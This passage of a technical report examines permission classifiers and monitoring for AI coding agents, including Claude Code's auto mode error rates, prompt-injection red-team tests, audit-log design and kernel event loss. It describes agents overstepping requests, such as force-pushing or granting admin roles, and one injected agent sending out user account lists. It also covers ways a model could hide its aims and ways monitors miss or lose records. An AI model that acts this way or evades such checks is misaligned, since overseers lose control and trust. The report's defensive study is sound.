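- It sends everything else to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services, file operations outside the project, and the creation of sub-agents.

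The reason for exempting project files applies better to program code than to Dana's measurements, which she may not keep under version control. She would need a fixed rule to protect the results folder.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot argue for a bad action. It also removes tool output, where a stranger might have planted instructions. If a file tells the agent to send the user's passwords to an outside address for "validation", the classifier does not receive the file, but it can still block the tool call because the user did not ask for it.

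The classifier doesn't see the agent's text or the tool output, so if the agent tries to cancel job 123 and the user never mentioned that number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found it in a list or made it up. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse on overeager actions when it also received the agent's text and the tool output. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested. Anthropic has since given it a few selected facts, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

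The classifier works in two stages. The first stage outputs only yes or no and has instructions to block if in doubt. If it blocks, the second stage receives the same input and reasons through the case before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning runs only occasionally.

Both stages use the same list of more than twenty kinds of action to block, the same exceptions, and the same description of what the user trusts. By default, the only trusted place is the repository the agent is working in. The classifier's instructions are to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

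When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to asking the user, or stops if no user is present.

Delegation needs an extra check because a sub-agent receives its instructions where a user's request would normally appear, so everything the first agent asked for would look authorised. The classifier therefore reviews the task when the first agent hands it over, and the sub-agent's actions before the results go back to the first agent.

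### Measured error rates

Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls from employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

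The false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions that the classifier misses. A rate of 17% among 52 actions is about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 actions also came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they exclude harmful actions that nobody noticed. The classifier might be more likely to miss those too.

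In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not mention force-pushing, which overwrites the shared history. Anthropic tried to correct this with different instructions, but all of them did more harm than good.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later tried to defeat the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, its miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set that Anthropic never received, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed. The attacks were more malicious than anything an agent would normally attempt, so 7% is not an estimate of the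 miss rate in ordinary use.

Anthropic also commissioned a test of prompt injection from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against current Claude models in auto mode. However, an average of only 0.09% succeeded against its latest models with no permission checks, so the test could show little about what the classifier contributed. Repeated runs of one scenario are not independent, so the rule of three should be applied to the 72 scenarios rather than the 720 attempts, and the result is then compatible with attacks succeeding in about 4% of similar scenarios. The same test is more informative about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where an automatic review mode reduced the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

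Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is hard to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in their tasks or caution, and a language model graded the sessions.

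### A test of ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode on requests whose purpose was clear but whose limits were easy to misjudge. Its 128 prompts involved four jobs: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and removing stored files. They varied in how explicit the instruction was, how many items it could cover, and how much damage a mistake would do.

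One prompt asked the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", where jobs with similar names belonged to other people or other tickets. For each prompt, a fixed rule determined which items the agent could change. The researchers ran the agent in isolated containers with simulated services, and a language model compared each action with the rule. A human reviewer agreed with that model on 88% of a sample of 50 actions.

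The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, of which 142 affected items outside the user's request. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). Some actions were exempt from review. The classifier missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it did judge and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. The agent completed 32.8% of tasks safely with auto mode, up only slightly from 29.7% without permission checks.

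Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their miss rate directly with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They also tested only one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in April 2026, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since. But their result fits Anthropic's account of its own misses, since both found that the classifier has trouble deciding exactly what the user's words cover.

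All these tests count an error only when an agent attempts the action. A checker might be willing to allow many harmful calls that the agent never happens to make. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, measured this by offering checkers calls that a task did not need. They generated 10,471 tests from the 97 ordinary tasks in AgentDojo and gave each unneeded call a weight, from 1 for a reversible action that affects only the user to 27 for an irreversible one that affects other people or money. Their measure of leakage is

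leakage = (total weight of unneeded calls allowed) / (total weight of all unneeded calls)

Suppose a task comes with 20 needless reads, each with weight 1, and one wrongful payment with weight 27. A checker that blocks every read but allows the payment has a leakage of 27/47, or 57%, even though it blocks 20 of the 21 calls.

In one of the real tasks, a user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, which should become 1,200. Auto mode allowed the correct change and blocked changes to 0 and 0.01. Progent allowed all three, and CaMeL blocked all three. A test that only recorded whether an attack succeeded could have given Progent and CaMeL the same score. Across all the tasks, two of the five checkers in the study had almost equal leakage, but agents completed 37 percentage points more tasks with one than with the other.

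### When dangerous actions are rare

The usefulness of a checker also depends on how often agents attempt something dangerous. Suppose agents attempt 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous, and the March error rates apply. The expected results are:

- false blocks: 0.4% × 9,990 ≈ 40
- dangerous actions caught: 83% × 10 ≈ 8
- dangerous actions missed: 17% × 10 ≈ 2

The classifier blocks about 48 actions, and about 40 of those were harmless. More generally, if a share d of actions is dangerous, the checker blocks a share f of harmless actions and misses a share m of dangerous ones, then the share of blocks that are justified is

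d(1 − m) / [d(1 − m) + (1 − d)f]

| Dangerous actions per 10,000 | False blocks | Caught | Missed | Justified blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 10 | 40 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 17% |
| 100 | 40 | 83 | 17 | 68% |

If every block alerted a security team, the team would spend most of its time on false alarms and might start to ignore the alerts, as users do with prompts. Auto mode avoids much of this problem because after a false block the agent usually only has to make another attempt. The calculation also shows why the second stage is useful. With 10 dangerous actions, the first stage alone would catch about nine but block 849 harmless ones. The second stage removes about 810 of those false blocks but lets through roughly one more dangerous action.

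A person with the blocking rate from the tester study would catch about one of the ten. But the classifier's two misses add up across many agents. An organisation whose agents attempt a million actions a day, with the same mix, would have about 170 misses daily. If the requests were as ambiguous as those Ji and colleagues wrote, the classifier would miss about seven in ten of the dangerous actions it judged.

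### Learned checkers and reference monitors

People must be able to analyse a reference monitor completely, but nobody can work out from a language model's parameters what it will allow. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore calls safety models "unpredictably probabilistic" and objects to using them as reference monitors.

The main objection is that a classifier is unpredictable. An attacker could in principle guess a cryptographic key, but cryptographers can show that the chance is negligible if certain well-studied problems are hard. No comparable bound exists for a classifier. It also can't be proved correct, because nobody has specified exactly which actions it should allow after which events.

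Explicit rules are also easier to improve safely than classifiers. If a designer only removes actions from the permitted set, every action that was already forbidden stays forbidden. Changing a classifier can let through actions that it used to block. When Apollo repeated its attacks on the improved version of auto mode, the classifier missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

The argument for learned checkers is that fixed rules often cannot express what matters. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing information, and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control. A rule that lets the agent assign roles would have allowed this, but a classifier blocked it because the role went far beyond the request. Without a classifier, a person would have to decide, and the tester study suggests that many people would approve.

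Both arguments support using a classifier within fixed limits. Let G be the set of actions that the fixed rules allow and C the set that the classifier approves. If an action needs both, the agent can perform only those in

G ∩ C

The classifier can then only block actions, so even if an attacker fools it every time, the agent still cannot act outside G. On Dana's machine, the fixed rules would make the results folder read-only, and the classifier would judge whether a particular test file counts as old.

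This protection disappears if the classifier may also approve exceptions to the fixed rules, for example by letting a command run outside the sandbox. A mistake then gives the agent a right it didn't have, so the classifier becomes part of the trusted computing base. The "hard deny" rules in auto mode, which cover actions such as sending secrets to outsiders, also depend on the classifier. Users cannot obtain exceptions to these rules, but the rules only work if the classifier correctly classifies an action as forbidden.

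Errico proposes sorting an agent's actions into groups. Actions in the first group, such as deleting a production database, are always forbidden, and a fixed rule blocks them regardless of context. Actions in the second are normally allowed but blocked if they don't fit the user's request, such as sending an outside email just after reading customer records. Actions in the third are normally refused but may go ahead if the user clearly asked for them, often after a person confirms. When the evidence is insufficient or contradictory, the system suspends the action until it has more information. The third group needs the most care because context can expand what the agent is allowed to do, and an attacker may have supplied some of that context.

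*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts such a combination, provided an independent mechanism authorises every protected action. It gives Claude Code's mix of a classifier, permission rules and an optional sandbox as one example. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### What an audit record needs

Some harmful actions will get past every check, and a record lets an operator find them and work out what to repair. A log entry showing only that a program deleted a file is rarely enough, because it leaves out what led to the deletion.

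Errico specifies what each record should contain. For one deletion by Dana's agent, it might be:

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Action and parameters | `remove_file` on `/project/testdata/run7.csv` |
| Identities | Dana, the service account, this agent session, and the rights they had at that moment |
| Context | Dana's original request, earlier actions, and the kinds of data the agent has read |
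| Decision | Allowed, with the rule that matched and the reason |
| Outcome | The removal program moved the file to the holding area |
| Time | 14:02:11 on the day of the request |

The identities have to be separate because an agent may act through Dana's account or one that several agents share. The system should also record actions it refused, changed or postponed, since repeated refusals may be the first sign that an attacker is influencing an agent.

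An agent that can edit its own records can hide what it did, so it must have no permission to write to them directly. Errico also requires a way to detect later changes, and for the stored context recommends a hash chain. A hash function H turns any text into a short code, and nobody can feasibly find a different text with the same code. The system stores each entry eₙ with

hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If someone alters the third entry, the code computed from it no longer matches the stored code, h₃. Correcting h₃ makes h₄ wrong, and so on to the end of the log. An attacker who controlled the whole log could recompute every later code, so the operator should regularly copy the latest code to another machine. The codes also cannot reveal an event the system never recorded.

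Records also create a risk because tool call parameters may include passwords or private text. Errico lists logs among the places where data can leak. An operator can remove secrets before storing an entry and restrict who may read the rest, though removing too much could make an incident impossible to reconstruct.

### Linking intent to system events

AgentSight links the text that an agent exchanges with its model to the system calls that follow. It runs outside the agent and collects data with eBPF programs. Some of these attach to the functions that encrypt and decrypt network traffic, where the text is still readable. Others record when processes start, open files or connect to the network. A filter in the kernel excludes most unrelated activity by keeping only events from the agent's process and its descendants.

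Suppose the model's response contains the command `rm /project/testdata/run7.csv`, and about 150 milliseconds later a shell descended from the agent's process runs `rm` and deletes that file. AgentSight can link the response to the deletion by the process ancestry, the short delay and the matching file name. The link is weaker if the agent starts a script that deletes files a minute later, because the delay is too long and the response may not name the files, which leaves only the ancestry.

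In one test by Zheng and colleagues, an agent was asked to download and build a program. The project's instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt, which the agent followed by sending the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. A second language model analyzed the merged events and flagged the actions as not fitting the task. In another test, AgentSight detected an agent repeating a failed web search without correcting its mistake.

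AgentSight slowed three coding tasks by 2.9% on average, with a range of 0.4% to 4.9%. The tests show that it can detect an attack, but not how many attacks it would miss or how often it would raise a false alarm on normal work. If attacks are as rare as in the example above, the false-alarm rate would largely determine whether operators could use it. The second model also reads text that an attacker may have written, which auto mode's classifier avoids.

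A model's text is evidence of its intent but not proof, because the model might leave out its real reason. Anthropic therefore treats checks on actions and checks on reasoning as complementary. Checking actions can stop a harmful command even if the model has concealed its purpose, and checking reasoning can detect a harmful plan whose steps each look harmless.

### Records lost under load

In systems that record kernel events, code in the kernel usually writes each event to a buffer in memory, and a separate program reads the buffer and saves the events. If events arrive faster than the program can save them, the buffer fills and the system discards new ones.

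Suppose the buffer holds one million events, programs produce 1.1 million a second, and the recorder can save 600,000 a second. The buffer gains 500,000 events a second, so it fills in two seconds. After that, the system loses 500,000 of every 1.1 million events, or about 45%.

*No Provenance Left Behind* (Mao, Ujcich and Ma, 2027) describes missing records as a failure of the reference monitor, which should record everything it checks. A user without special rights can cause this failure, deliberately or by running a very busy program. In the paper's demonstration, someone copied a secret folder to another computer during heavy activity elsewhere on the machine, and the copying left almost no trace. An agent that searches a whole disk with many parallel processes could hide another agent's actions in the same way, even if neither was trying to.

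Event loss depends partly on the scheduler, because the recorder can save events only when it gets processor time. A scheduler that treats all programs fairly may give the recorder too little. One earlier solution makes each busy process save its own events, but it needs a particular Intel hardware feature and an old Linux kernel.

Venus, the system that Mao and colleagues built, is a learned scheduler that slows programs when they produce events too quickly. It has one main queue and three restricted queues. Each restricted queue has a waiting time, and tasks in it can run only after that much time has passed since the queue last ran. For each restricted queue i, Venus calculates

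hᵢ = (time since the queue last ran) / (its waiting time)

It picks the queue with the highest value among those that contain a task and have a value of at least 1. If the waiting times are 2, 4 and 8 milliseconds and the queues last ran 3, 8 and 6 milliseconds ago, the values are 1.5, 2 and 0.75, so the second queue runs next. If no restricted queue is ready, the main queue runs.

A small neural network chooses the queue for each task, using 11 inputs that describe how the task behaves and how full the event buffer is. In training, its reward falls in proportion to the share of events that the system discards, and rises when processors spend less time idle. Without the reward for less idle time, the network could avoid any penalty by slowing every busy program.

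Mao and colleagues compared Venus with the Linux default and two other schedulers. The table gives the share of events that Sysdig, a widely used recording program, lost in the two most demanding tests.

| Scheduler | Parallel file search | Web server |
|---|---|---|
| Linux default | 39.3% | 5.9% |
| LAVD | 98.5% | 51.4% |
| Rusty | 98.5% | 52.9% |
| Venus | 0% | 0% |

Event loss also depends on the recorder. With eAudit, another recorder, the Linux default lost no events in the file search and LAVD lost 15.1%. Venus lost no events in any test with either recorder.

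Preventing the losses slowed programs in the two demanding tests with Sysdig, where they took an average of 49% longer under Venus than under the Linux default. The default was faster partly because the system was discarding events. In the lighter tests, Venus ranged from about 1% slower to 7% faster than the default. Short messages passed back and forth between programs took up to 20 times as long, although the delay stayed below 0.3 milliseconds.

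The queues, rather than the learning, seem to provide much of the protection. A version with the same queues and hand-written thresholds also avoided losses, but the researchers had to tune it on the test workloads. Learning reduced the need for this tuning and made the system faster with Sysdig.

Mao and colleagues can prove that every queue eventually runs, but they have no formal guarantee that Venus will record every event. In one experiment, a version of the network that received no information about the event buffer prevented losses with 50 parallel searches, the number used in training, but lost 55% of events with 288. The full version passed that test but might still fail on a different machine or workload. The training reward also counts all events equally, although losing the only record of a program sending out a file could matter more than losing thousands of routine reads.

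Operators can rely less on the scheduler for the most important records. Agents make far fewer tool calls than system calls, so a supervising system can write a record of each tool call to storage before letting it run, and refuse the call if the write fails. Doing the same for every system call would slow the whole machine. For system calls, the recorder can at least count the events it discards, so that an investigator doesn't mistake a gap in the log for a period of little activity.
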